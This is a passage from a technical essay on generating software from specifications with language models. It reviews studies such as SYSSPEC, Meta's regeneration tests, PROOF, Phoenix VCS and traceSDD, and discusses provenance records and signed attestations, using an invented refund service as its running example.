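Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) wrote much more precise specifications in *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* than those in that experiment. Their framework, SYSSPEC, generates a file system, the part of an operating system that organises data into files and folders. The generated file system has 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of C, close in size to the invented refund service.

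SYSSPEC specifications have three layers. Take the function that creates a new file or folder:

- The functionality layer lists what must be true before the function runs (the path and name are valid) and afterwards (either the new entry exists and the function returns 0, or it returns −1). It also contains invariants, such as that the top-level folder always exists.
- The modularity layer lists which functions in other modules this one may rely on, and what it guarantees to the modules that call it.
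- The concurrency layer states which locks the function holds before and after it runs. A lock stops two simultaneous operations from changing the same item.

The specification is in structured English, with formulas where English would be imprecise. For example, it gives the size of a file after a write as max(old size, offset + length), because "update the size if necessary" would leave the model to infer when an update is necessary.

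The researchers added the layers one at a time to see what each contributed, and had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 generate every module. They counted a module as correct if it passed all the tests and they judged from reading it that it was equivalent to a version they had written by hand.

| What the generator had | Correct modules without locking | Correct modules with locking |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 12 of 40 | 0 of 5 |
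| Functionality and modularity | 40 of 40 | 0 of 5 |
| All three layers | 40 of 40 | 4 of 5 |
| All three layers, plus a checking agent | 40 of 40 | 5 of 5 |

Most of the improvement came from the modularity layer. Without it, modules failed mainly because their interfaces didn't match. The locking modules needed the concurrency layer, and SYSSPEC has the generator write each module without locks first, then add them in a second pass. A checking agent reviews the code against the specification and returns it with comments. There were only five locking modules, so the improvement from four to five with this agent could be luck. In slides for a talk on the project, Liu and colleagues report that about 30% of modules needed at least one retry, so even specifications this precise often didn't produce acceptable code on the first attempt.

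For comparison, the researchers gave models an ordinary description of each module and the code of the modules it depends on. The best model got about 82% of the modules right this way, and all of them right with SYSSPEC.

However, Liu and colleagues based the design on AtomFS, an earlier file system with a formal proof of correctness, and reused some conditions from its formal specification. The shop has nothing like that for refunds. The generated file system also keeps its data in memory and isn't designed to survive a crash, which leaves out much of what makes real file systems difficult. When something went wrong, the researchers still began by finding the bug in the generated C, although most of the problems were in the specification.

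An auditor can also use the modularity layer to work out which modules a change ought to affect, without reading the code. If the change alters what a module guarantees, the team has to revisit every module that relies on it, continuing until it reaches modules whose own guarantees stay the same. The auditor can then ask about any other modules that changed.

### How long a specification should be

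Monperrus recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, and splitting or restructuring any section that readers can't understand without consulting another. The refund service has 40 requirements, so that limit would allow an average of fewer than 40 words for each, and requirement 12 takes about 60. The limit is more realistic for a single component, such as the 300 lines that decide whether a purchase qualifies. Splitting a specification also helps the generator. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into one prompt made results worse, because models had trouble following long, complex instructions. SYSSPEC avoids this by generating one module at a time, none longer than 500 lines.

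Monperrus also advises treating any behavior the specification omits as intentionally undefined. This works for a new program, but Hyrum's law makes it risky for one that already has users. The accompanying checklist is more useful to the shop. It involves checking whether the specification describes each call to another system and each error condition in the generated code. The shop should do this with version 1 before replacing it, because checking only version 2 would miss the list of paid requests, which version 2 doesn't contain.

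Monperrus advises that a specification describe inputs, outputs and conditions, and leave out how the program works inside. Naming a particular library, for example, is usually too much detail. Specifying the method is justified, though, when a poor one can cause harm that tests easily miss. Di Santi's pricing specification forbids floating-point arithmetic in all money calculations because it can introduce small rounding errors. Liu and colleagues describe in detail the locking procedure for renaming a file, because models kept getting it wrong otherwise.

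Tools can write specifications that are far longer than necessary. When Böckeler asked one tool, Kiro, to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Another, spec-kit, created many files that repeated one another and the existing code. Böckeler found them tedious and would rather have reviewed the code. This is a serious problem for auditing, because people will skim a long, repetitive specification just as they would a 4,000-line diff. Predrag Radenkovic, whose company Codeplain sells a specification-based tool, is more optimistic. He says in an interview by Crnjanski, *The Real Source of Truth Is No Longer Code*, that engineers are poor at writing precise specifications but willing to review them thoroughly, so Codeplain has agents write the drafts. The two accounts are compatible if the drafts are short. For the change from 30 days to 14, the reviewer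 should see an edit to requirement 12, not a new document about refunds.

A more basic objection is that a specification precise enough to fix all behavior is already a program. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using a specification that OpenAI published for Symphony, a program that coordinates coding agents. OpenAI invites readers to have an agent build Symphony from it in any language. Gonzalez points out that much of the document is a database schema and program logic in prose, and that some of it is pseudocode. It is already a sixth the size of OpenAI's own implementation. Even so, when Gonzalez had Claude Code build a Haskell version, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on a trivial task.

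The SYSSPEC specifications had fewer lines than the generated C for every layer and feature that Liu and colleagues compared. But the complete specification they print for one function, which searches a Linux directory cache, is clearly longer than the function's 35 or so lines of C. Code that depends on delicate locking, as this function does, may be close to the worst case.

Brooker (2025) replies to this kind of objection that almost all programs have always started from natural language, because customers and managers describe what they want imprecisely. That is true, but programmers then settled the details in code, and the code was kept. Full regeneration discards those decisions, so any that matter have to be recorded in the specification or the tests. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* places the lowest total cost at a moderate amount of specification, with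 some structure, some concrete examples, and enough executable checks that reviewers don't have to guess.

A specification can be much shorter than the program if it leaves open every decision where any choice would do. Requirement 41, for example, doesn't specify how the service stores the IDs, and nobody outside the service should be able to tell how it does. The hard part is knowing which choices nobody depends on, and by Hyrum's law there are fewer than the team is likely to think.

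### What formal models guaranteed

In model-driven development, as in the Simulink example, a team describes the program in a formal model and a conventional generator turns the model into code. Böckeler worked on several such projects. Their models were either diagrams in a customised form of UML, a standard notation for software designs, or text in a small special-purpose language, and the teams built their own generators. A model might define a screen and refer to the data fields it displays.

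Because a program could parse these models, the team could build tools that helped authors keep them valid, complete and consistent. For example, such a tool can report that a screen refers to a field that doesn't exist before anyone generates code. If the requirements are written in English, someone has to notice that mistake, and a language model may invent the missing field.

GeneXus, a commercial platform, applied the same approach to large business systems. As Di Santi describes it, developers maintained a formal model of data definitions, business rules, transactions and reports, and GeneXus generated code from it in languages such as Cobol, Java and C#, which the developers didn't read. The generator was deterministic, so the same model always produced the same code. An auditor who trusts such a generator can review a change by reading only the difference between the old and new models,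 because the generator treats the unchanged parts as it did before. The auditor can't assume this of a language model, even for the 39 refund requirements that nobody changed.

A deterministic generator can't check whether the model it is given matches what the business needs. If a GeneXus developer had forgotten about repeated requests, every version of the system would have paid twice until somebody noticed. That fault would at least be easier to investigate than one that comes and goes between generations.

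Amani, Hixon and colleagues went further with Cogent, a restricted language for writing file systems. Its compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is a correct translation of the source. The auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler, because a separate program can check the proof. SYSSPEC borrows the form of its specifications from the same tradition, but relies on tests and another language model to check the code against them.

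Model-driven development offered these guarantees, but Böckeler thinks it never took off for business applications because it worked at an awkward level of abstraction and brought too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove some of that burden, but Böckeler worries that maintained specifications could end up as inflexible as model-driven development and as unpredictable as language models.

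A team can limit the unpredictability by writing the regular parts of the specification in a formal notation. In the refund service, the refund windows fit in a small table with a row for each type of goods. A short conventional program can check that every type appears exactly once and turn the table into code the same way every time. The shop could then change 30 to 14 without using a language model. Requirement 41 doesn't fit in a table, so the shop would still depend on a language model or a programmer to implement it correctly.

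## Testing whether the specification is complete

People who know a program well often miss what its specification leaves out, because they fill the gaps from memory. In a regeneration test, an agent that has never seen the code rebuilds the program from the specification, and the team can run the two versions side by side to check whether they behave the same. In Fowler's deletion test, by contrast, the team only imagines the rebuild.

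### How to run the test

The steps below combine practices from several experiments.

1. Save an exact copy of the specification and use only that copy. If someone corrects a requirement halfway through, the team can't tell which wording led to which program.
2. Write checks from sources other than the specification, such as the old program's behavior, records of past faults, and what support staff know about customers. The old program should pass them, and a copy with parts removed should fail.
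3. Give the specification to several agents in separate sessions. None of them may see the old code, its history, its tests or another agent's work.
4. Run the checks on every rebuild. Then give all the rebuilds and the old program the same inputs, and list every difference in behavior.
5. Find the cause of each difference. The specification may omit a rule or state it ambiguously, the agent may have ignored a clear rule, or the check may be wrong. Some differences don't matter to anyone, and the team can leave those choices open.
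6. Revise the specification, add a test for each new rule, and repeat with new agents. Keep some checks back for the final round.

The source of the checks matters most. The refund service's tests came from its 40 requirements, which don't cover double payment, so a rebuild that pays a refund twice passes every test. Recorded customer requests could supply the missing case, as could a support worker who remembers complaints about dropped connections.

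Comparing the rebuilds with each other also helps when there is no old program. Monperrus suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing whatever is visible from outside the resulting programs, because a disagreement reveals an ambiguity in the specification. If the agents also list their assumptions, as Di Santi's prompts require, the team can compare the lists before running anything.

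### Meta's test of 72 code changes

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tested specifications for 72 changes that developers at Meta had made with an AI coding assistant. For each change, a model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification. Each specification gave the purpose of the change, the essential design decisions, any facts an agent couldn't find in the surrounding code, and a list of requirements. A new agent then started from the code as it was before the change and tried to make the change from the specification alone.

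Models extracted the checks from the conversation, the finished code and the developer's summary, but not from the specification. Three graders then scored each rebuild:

| Grader | What it measures | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | share of the tests from the developer's session that pass, allowing for renamed functions | 3 |
| Conditions | share of yes-or-no questions about behavior with the answer yes | 2 |
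| Overall judgement | whether a model considers the rebuild equivalent to the original, given the conversation | 1 |

score = 3 × tests + 2 × conditions + judgement

For comparison, other agents worked from the summaries developers had written for code review. One change was to a program that deletes leftover records. The developer's summary explained the main idea but didn't mention that the program must count failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one. The rebuild from this summary didn't compile, so it passed neither of the two tests. It met 3 of the 12 conditions and failed the overall judgement, for a score of 3 × 0 + 2 × 3/12 + 0 = 0.5. The rebuild from the model's specification scored 6.

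| | Developers' summaries | Models' specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 6 | 4.23 | 5.06 |
| Passed the tests | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| Passed the conditions | 64.0% | 86.8% |
| Passed the overall judgement | 50.0% | 66.2% |

The results for the models' specifications cover 68 of the 72 changes, because technical faults stopped the other four before grading. Only 54.4% of the 68 passed all three graders. This pass rate is a better measure of completeness than the mean score of 5.06, because a single missing rule can do serious damage while lowering the score by only a fraction of a point.

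The models' specifications were about three times as long as the summaries, but length doesn't explain the whole difference. When Paltenghi and Chandra asked for much shorter specifications, the new ones averaged 2,117 characters, almost the same length as the summaries, and still scored 4.81.

The researchers also ran the checks on code that should fail. On the code from before the change, the tests still passed for 58% of the changes, so the grader that awards half of the points often couldn't detect whether the change was present. The conditions never passed on that code, but they still passed in 47% of cases when a model deleted about half of each change. A specification could therefore omit a good deal of behavior without losing many points.

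The experiment also used one model for every job, from writing the specification to rebuilding and grading the code. Di Santi warns that a model may approve its own mistakes and wants conventional programs to do the checking. Meta's tests executed the code, but the other two graders relied on a model's reading of it.

### How revision raised the score to 5.74

For the 31 changes that scored below 6, a model rewrote the specification up to three times. It could see the original code, the failed rebuild, the condition that had failed and the grader's explanation. After each rewrite a new agent rebuilt the change, and the researchers kept whichever specification had scored highest so far. This raised 26 of the 31 scores and brought the mean for all 68 changes from 5.06 to 5.74.

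Keeping the best of several attempts can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrevised specification leads to full marks half the time. If the first attempt falls short, three more attempts have an 87.5% chance of earning full marks at least once. The real scores did vary by chance. When agents rebuilt each change three times from the same specification, the standard deviation of a change's scores averaged 0.49 points. To measure how much revising the specifications helped, the researchers would have needed to give the unrevised ones the same number of extra attempts.

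The same checks guided the revision and scored it. A revised specification may therefore cover the failed condition but still lack rules that nobody checked. To avoid both problems, a team can score the final specification on several new rebuilds, using the checks it held back.

More literal specifications also scored higher. When the researchers had the model keep file names, identifiers and pieces of code, the mean score rose to 5.55. These specifications contained 62.6% of the distinctive names and values in the original change, compared with 38.6% for the standard ones. The pass rate for the overall judgement, which involves a direct comparison with the original code, rose from 66% to 89%.

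Paltenghi and Chandra attribute much of the gain to copying. That is probably right, but the test pass rate also rose from 72% to 87%, so some of the copied detail must have been useful. A team could paste its whole program into the specification and get a perfect score without helping reviewers at all. The score is only meaningful alongside the specification's length and how much code it contains.

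### From one change to a whole program

Rebuilding one change inside an existing repository is much easier than rebuilding a whole system, because the agent can read the surrounding code to learn the naming conventions, the build settings, which functions are available and what other code expects from the part it is changing. Paltenghi and Chandra therefore had their specifications spell out only what an agent couldn't discover for itself. They also mention in their instructions for writing specifications that the tests for the change are already in the working directory, so the rebuilding agents could presumably read those too. An agent that rebuilds the refund service from nothing has neither the surrounding code nor the tests to read.

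Monperrus had a small but complete program, a coding agent, rebuild itself from a 926-word specification. The original and the rebuilt version came from the same one-line instruction, which asked for a single Python file. Monperrus checked both by hand and found that they satisfied the specification.

This shows that a 926-word specification can be enough, but the program, a coding agent, was a favorable choice. Current models have a lot of information about coding agents and can fill many gaps with sensible defaults. They have much less information about one shop's agreement with its publishers. Earlier and smaller models produced programs that were invalid or behaved incorrectly, so whether a specification is complete enough depends partly on which model uses it.

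*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* tests repeatability. Di Santi had GPT-5.6 Luna write ten programs that price orders and ten that decide who may access a document or setting. The model wrote each program in a separate run, using LLVM IR, a low-level language that compilers use internally. All 20 programs passed all of their tests, with more than 1,000 test cases per program.

Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The larger limitation in testing for completeness is that Di Santi derived the checks from the specifications. For example, the pricing specification doesn't settle whether `us-ca` is acceptable for `US-CA`, an ambiguity Di Santi points out in one of the prompts. Without a test for `us-ca`, ten programs could treat it differently and all pass. Anyone who writes such a test is making a decision that belongs in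 the specification. The access specification also lists 14 example cases that the tests must include, but the results show only 12 for each program, so the checks are worth auditing too.

The largest rebuilds come from *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, whose system, PROOF, writes a structured description of every function in a codebase. The description includes inputs, outputs, errors, calls to other functions and any data the function changes. A model then rebuilds the code from these descriptions alone. The measure of success is

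fidelity = tests that both the original and the rebuild pass ÷ tests that the original passes

so a rebuild loses nothing for failing a test that the original also fails. The researchers tried it on three widely used Python projects:

| Project | Lines of code | First attempt | After two rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 9,502 | 84.9% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 29,224 | 83.5% | 100% |
| Pytest | 37,770 | 0% | 96.8% |

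Only the first attempt measures the original specification. During the repairs, failing tests guided changes to both the code and the specification, so the last column includes information from the tests. Pytest's 0% does not mean its specification was useless, because one fault can make every test fail in a tightly connected program. A single round of repair raised the figure to 91.24%. The number of failed tests is therefore a poor guide to the number of gaps in the specification, and someone has to trace the failures to their causes.

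The three projects are public, so the model may have memorized some of their code. Memorization can't fully explain the results, because first attempts from three other kinds of description scored only 0–30% on Seaborn. PROOF's description of Seaborn is 126,743 words long, more than four words per line of code. A specification that long may be close to complete, but few people would read all of it.

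Average scores can also be high when a document omits something important. In *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026) convert code to text and back, producing documentation for developers and for managers in between. When they turned technical documents into business documents, recall and faithfulness both averaged 0.99, but 2 of the 24 sections failed. One distorted the rules for updating inventory, and the other left out an important report.

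The same researchers propose comparing the connections inside the old and new programs, such as one part calling another or reading a table. Their measure is the share of old connections that remain in the new program. In the refund service, this comparison could reveal that nothing reads the list of paid requests any more, even if no test sends a request twice. But many lost connections will be harmless, because a rebuild can organise its code differently.

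### When the specification isn't at fault

A rebuild can also fail because the agent handles the specification badly. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) had agents build a tool that converts database scripts from Oracle to PostgreSQL, then exchanged specifications between the agents. They tested the tools on 1,802 scripts. The table shows the share of converted scripts that were valid SQL, the language of both databases.

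| Specification | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| Kiro's | 0%, then 2.3% when repeated | 43.4% |
| Kiro's, after the agent rewrote it | 43.6% | 14.1% |

Kiro's specification presumably contained the necessary facts, since Copilot did about as well with it as with its own. Gemini nearly always failed with Kiro's specification until Gemini rewrote it, but rewriting it made Copilot's result much worse. The exact figures deserve little weight because most combinations ran only once, and the two runs of Gemini with Kiro's specification scored 0.68 and 0.035 on another measure, overlap with the expected scripts.

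If one agent fails, it makes sense to try another before adding requirements. If the second succeeds, the first may have misread a rule in the specification, or the second may have guessed a missing one. The team can find out which by looking for the rule in the specification. The team should also test with the generator it uses in production, and repeat the test when it changes models.

### Errors that independent versions share

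Having several agents build the same program is an old idea. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a system runs them together so that a correct version can make up for a faulty one. A regeneration test uses the same arrangement to find ambiguities in the specification. Both uses depend on the versions not all containing the same mistake.

Separately written versions of a program often share failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found that they did not fail independently. A later experiment with better-trained programmers and a more stable specification had far fewer shared failures, so the amount of overlap can vary.

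A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why overlap is normal even if the teams never talk to each other. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000. If instead all failures occur on the hardest 2% of inputs, where half the programs fail, two programs fail together on 1 input in 200.

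Almeida and colleagues measured this overlap in programs written by people and by 14 language models for three programming-contest problems. The models' programs also shared failures, although often less than people's did. On one problem, about the prime factors of factorials, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed on each of 98 of the 99 inputs. Only four inputs had a failure rate that high among people's programs. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble with details such as the exact output format. In such a case, a team that compares models only with one another could get the same wrong answer from several of them.

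On another problem, programs receive two whole numbers and do a calculation for every number between them. About 43% of the programs written by people failed on a group of 3,725 inputs, compared with about 2.5% of those written by the commercial models. The test set contains exactly 3,725 inputs in which the first number is larger than the second, which means many of the people probably assumed that the smaller number comes first.

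That is the kind of unstated assumption a regeneration test should find. At those failure rates, five programs written by people would have about a 93% chance of disagreeing on these inputs, but five written by commercial models would have only about a 12% chance, so the models' good results would have hidden the ambiguity. The models may have known about the trap, since contest problems and their solutions have been online for years.

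A team can reduce the overlap in failures by using programs from different sources. Almeida and colleagues usually found fewer shared failures between a person's program and a model's than between two programs by people or two by models. Using different programming languages also often helped. Increasing the randomness of the models' output reduced the overlap on two of the three problems, but fewer of the resulting programs worked.

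Meta's experiment provides some evidence that rebuilds of larger programs share errors. Paltenghi and Chandra compared the text of rebuilds from the same specification, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs in which both rebuilds passed averaged 0.888, and pairs in which both failed averaged 0.856. Unrelated changes scored about 0.18 on a similar measure. The researchers conclude that a gap in the specification tends to lead agents to the same wrong solution. Similar text doesn't prove that two programs have the same fault, and all the rebuilds came from one model working in one repository. Still, the results are a reason not to treat agreement between rebuilds as proof that the specification is complete.

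### Five rebuilds of the refund service

Suppose the shop gives its 40 requirements to five agents, and all five rebuilds pass the existing tests. (All the results here are invented.) One of the new checks, based on a support worker's account of dropped connections, sends the same request twice. Version 1 and three of the rebuilds pay once, but the other two rebuilds pay twice. The team finds no rule about this in the requirements, so it adds "Never pay the same request twice."

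In the next round, five new agents rebuild the service from the revised specification. All five versions now refuse an exact repeat of a request, but they handle a second request with the same ID and a different amount differently. Three reject it, one pays the new amount, and one returns the earlier response. The team has to decide what counts as the same request, which leads to the longer wording of requirement 41.

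The first round could easily have gone differently. If each rebuild has a probability p of including the protection, the chance that five rebuilds disagree is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

| Chance that one rebuild includes the protection | Chance that five rebuilds disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |

Good models may well be near the bottom of this table, since the protection is common. If 95% of generated versions included it, all five rebuilds would probably behave exactly like version 1, and the team would see no reason to add a requirement. But over a year of weekly regeneration, the shop would have a 93% chance of getting at least one version that pays twice. The check that sends a request twice would catch that version, provided the team had kept the check in the evaluation suite after it found nothing in the rebuilds.

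All five might also leave the protection out. They would then agree with one another, but comparing them with version 1 would reveal the difference if some input repeats a request. If no input does, adding more agents won't help.

The team can look for such blind spots before any agent starts by removing parts of version 1 one at a time and running the checks after each removal. If every check still passes with the list of paid requests disabled, a rebuild could lose that behavior without anyone noticing, and the team can decide whether it needs a requirement.

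## Recording how each version was made

Even with a well-tested specification, someone will eventually need to find out how a particular version was made, perhaps because a customer has received two refunds for one purchase. They won't learn much from the edit history of regenerated code, so the team has to keep a separate record for each version.

### What the edit history no longer explains

A real example is chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it from scratch with Claude in early 2026. Git attributes all 3,931 lines of the new version to Blanchard, according to Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy*. But Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes a statement that Blanchard "did not write the code by hand". Looking up a line's author therefore shows who is responsible for the line, but not why it is there.

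Fowler argues in *Provenance Is the New Version Control* (2026) that a diff used to be a fair record of decisions because a person chose each edit. When a model writes the code, a diff contains only the results of decisions and can't show which requirement made a change necessary.

Fowler wants teams to store the reasons instead, and uses a function that checks email addresses as an example. Under its specification, the function should accept addresses of the form local@domain, reject anything without exactly one @, and not attempt to cover the full official standard. The agent then writes a plan, such as using a simple pattern and no outside libraries. If someone later adds a requirement to accept internationalized domain names, the affected parts of the plan change first, and then the code changes. Anyone who asks why the code changed can follow the links back to the new requirement.

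In this design, each requirement and each part of the plan has a hash, a short string computed from its content. Identical content always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. A hash of the whole structure identifies the version, but it doesn't cover the generated code. Fowler concedes that a generator may write different programs from identical inputs. Those programs would have the same version hash, so the team also needs to store a hash of the code.

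Fowler also admits that current generators don't produce stable plans of this kind, and that agents make assumptions without recording them. A stored plan is still useful, but the code may not follow it, so an auditor should check the plan against the code.

### A provenance record for version 2

A provenance record lists whatever went into a version, the results of the checks, and who approved it. A short one for version 2 of the refund service might look like this (all details are invented):

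| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for the run | publishers now reimburse the shop for 14 days only |
| Specification | revision 58, with its hash; requirement 12 changed from 30 days to 14 |
| Model and prompts | exact model version and settings; hashes of both prompts |
| Tools and dependencies | agent program 3.2, compiler 14.1, payment library 6.0.3 |
| Other material the agent read | 12 pages of the payment provider's documentation; access to version 1 blocked |
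| Output | 4,012 lines, with their hash; third attempt, after two that failed tests |
| Evaluation suite | revision 31, with its hash; 212 of 212 tests passed |
| Approver | R. Osei, 25 February; read the specification change and test report, but not the code |

If a customer then receives two refunds, an investigator can retrieve revision 58 and find no requirement about repeated requests. Revision 31 of the evaluation suite has no test for them either, and the generator couldn't access version 1, which had the protection. The investigator can therefore explain the fault without reading the 4,012 lines. These records don't show why version 1 had the protection, so the shop should keep the old edit history too.

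The record needs more than a model's product name, because providers can update a model without renaming it. A hash lets someone check that a stored file is the right one, but it can't restore a lost file, so the shop also has to keep the specification, prompts, code and tests themselves. The number of attempts matters because, as with Meta's revised specifications, repeated tries can succeed by luck. Even with a complete record, the shop might not get the same code if it repeated the run.

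### How Phoenix connects requirements to files

The team can use this record to explain a version as a whole, but to explain a single file, they also need to know which requirements it came from. *Phoenix VCS* describes a reference implementation of Fowler's design that tracks this in five stages. The numbers below are for its example, a task-tracking program called TaskFlow.

1. **Specification files (3).** People write these in ordinary text, and Phoenix never changes them.
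2. **Clauses (14).** Phoenix divides the files into blocks of text. Each block gets one hash of its wording and another that also covers its heading and neighboring clauses.
3. **Requirement nodes (54).** Phoenix extracts individual statements from the clauses and labels each as a requirement, constraint, invariant or definition. "Task titles must not exceed 200 characters" is a constraint. Fixed rules do the extraction by default, but a language model can do it instead.
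4. **Implementation units (11).** Each unit covers a group of nodes. It has a contract, a list of what its code may depend on, and a risk tier. For a low-risk unit, Phoenix requires only basic automatic checks. Payment code also needs several kinds of tests and a note on possible threats, and the most critical code needs a person's approval or a formal proof.
5. **Generated files (11).** A model writes the code for each unit. Phoenix stores a hash of every file, along with the model, a hash of the prompt template, the version of Phoenix and the time.

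Phoenix stores links between stages and between related nodes, 283 in total for TaskFlow. Of these, 25 trace each clause to a single specification file and each generated file to a single unit. The other 258 all involve the 54 requirement nodes, so the quality of the record depends mostly on how well Phoenix extracts and connects those requirements.

When someone edits the specification, Phoenix uses selective invalidation: it finds the clauses whose hashes have changed, follows their links forward, and regenerates only the affected units. If the shop had divided up the refund service this way, changing 30 days to 14 would have left the payment code unchanged, including its unwritten protection against double payment, at least until a payment requirement changed.

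Selective invalidation can regenerate more code than necessary. A node's hash includes the hashes of the clauses it came from, so editing one sentence affects every node from that clause, about four on average in TaskFlow. Hashes also depend on wording, so "two weeks" and "14 days" have different ones, although the document describes identity as based on meaning. A missing link is more dangerous than unnecessary regeneration, because Phoenix would leave old code in place after its requirement had changed.

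Phoenix therefore tries to classify each change. It ignores changes in formatting. When the wording changes, it follows the links from the changed text. When the words are the same but their context has changed, it also includes neighboring nodes. It can pass changes it can't classify to a language model or a person. Phoenix raises an alarm when more than 15% of recent changes are uncertain, because it can no longer reliably determine what to regenerate.

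People sometimes edit generated code by hand, for example to fix an urgent fault at night. Phoenix detects the edit because the file no longer matches its hash, and it blocks further work until someone labels the edit in one of three ways:

- The edit should become a requirement.
- It is a permanent exception, signed by a responsible person.
- It is a temporary patch with an expiry date.

If a programmer adds a check for repeated requests to version 2 after the first complaint, the first label is correct because it leads to requirement 41.

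The document describes Phoenix as a work in progress and reports no evaluation. It leaves open how often the context hashes are misleading and whether an upgraded language model would extract the same requirements. Phoenix also has no field for other files or web pages the model read while writing the code.

### Citing a requirement on every line

The traceSDD method connects requirements to individual lines of code instead of whole files. The model cites the requirement behind each non-trivial line in a comment such as `# [REQ-003.1.2]`. A script then reports any line whose citation doesn't match the specification, on the assumption that the line does something nobody asked for.

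Panda (2026) tested this in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, using 20 Python tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 for GLM-5-turbo. The models worked from a traceSDD specification with citations, the same specification without them, a specification in Spec Kit format, or one in OpenSpec format. Three separate runs of each combination produced 840 implementations. Implementations in all four conditions passed every functional test.

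Panda then planted unrequested code in copies of the programs. The additions were extra functions, unauthorised imports or performance features such as caching, and none broke a test. When the code contained citations, the script found 86.4% of the additions in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's. It raised no false alarms on 210 unaltered programs. It necessarily scored 0% in the other three conditions, because their code contained no citations to check.

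The detection rates are a poor guide to real use because the planted lines cited nonexistent requirements, such as REQ-099.1.1, and the script searches for exactly such citations. Panda traces misses in Claude's programs to lines with no citation. The script would also miss a line that wrongly cites a real requirement. The lack of false alarms is a reason for caution, because it means neither model ever cited a nonexistent requirement on its own. If any of those 210 programs contained unrequested code, the script missed it.

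Citations on lines of code can't reveal a missing behavior, because there is no line to attach a citation to. Version 2 of the refund service would still pay twice even if every line correctly cited one of the 40 requirements.

Citations also made separate runs less alike. Panda removed the comments and compared the remaining text, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Specification | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
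|---|---|---|
| traceSDD, without citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |
| traceSDD, with citations | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| OpenSpec | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Spec Kit | 0.460 | 0.434 |

Panda attributes the effect to the models placing their citations differently from run to run. That can't be the direct cause, because the comparison ignored comments. Perhaps the models also arranged the code differently to fit the citations in. In the GLM study, the effect was largest on easy tasks and wasn't statistically significant on hard or large ones, so it may matter less for a program the size of the refund service.

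Panda also counts as confirmed a prediction that the results did not meet. The prediction, fixed in advance, was that traceSDD would have higher similarity than Spec Kit with an effect size above 0.5, but the effect sizes were 0.47 and 0.42.

Citations are still useful for finding all the code labeled as implementing a requirement, and Panda suggests adding a check for uncited lines. Someone also has to check that the citations are correct, at least in code that handles money.

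### What a signature proves

An unsigned record is easy to alter. To sign it, a person or a service uses a private key to compute a signature from the record's content, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the record and that it hasn't changed since. The record could still be false, or someone unauthorized could have used the key.

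An attestation is a signed statement about how software was produced or checked. in-toto is a framework for making attestations about each step in producing software. Each has a subject, which gives the hash of a file, and a claim about that file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a standard claim about builds, the step that turns code into a runnable program. The claim covers the type of build, its parameters, its dependencies and the service that ran it, so that users can compare these with what they expected.

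An attestation's value depends on who produces it. At Build Level 1, SLSA requires only that an attestation exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service has to generate and sign it, and at Level 3 that service also needs strong protection against tampering. The same principle makes sense for agents, because a signature adds little if the agent that writes the code also fills in the record and holds the signing key.

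For regenerated software, the step in which the generator turns the specification into code matters more than the build that follows. SLSA 1.2, the current version, adds a track for source code that includes its history and provenance. A team could also describe the generation step in SLSA's build format. The specification and prompts would be parameters, the model and everything the agent read would be dependencies, and the new code would be the subject.

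The list of dependencies will often be incomplete. *package v1*, the documentation for an in-toto software library, requires only "best effort" completeness, even at Build Level 3. It gives the example of a script that downloads another file during the build. An agent that searches the web can read dozens of files nobody anticipated.

Signing also doesn't stop a team from deleting an inconvenient record or signing a replacement with an earlier date. A transparency log such as Sigstore's Rekor makes this detectable by keeping a public list of entries that outsiders can check. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a similar log, built for AI-assisted programming on a public test blockchain. It is a small demonstration with only 14 live entries, but the limits the paper describes apply to signed logs generally. The log can show that a record existed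 by a certain time, where it came in the order of entries, and which key submitted it. Someone could still invent a record before submitting it, so the log can't show that a prompt is genuine or that a build succeeded.

Santos recommends established services such as Rekor for teams that need only timestamps. Published material is permanent, so teams have to scan it for passwords and other secrets before publishing it. The shop could avoid much of that risk by publishing only the hash of each record.

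Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for evidence of this kind. The team decides in advance what each source is able to establish, and then

trusted properties = properties the evidence claims ∩ properties its source can establish

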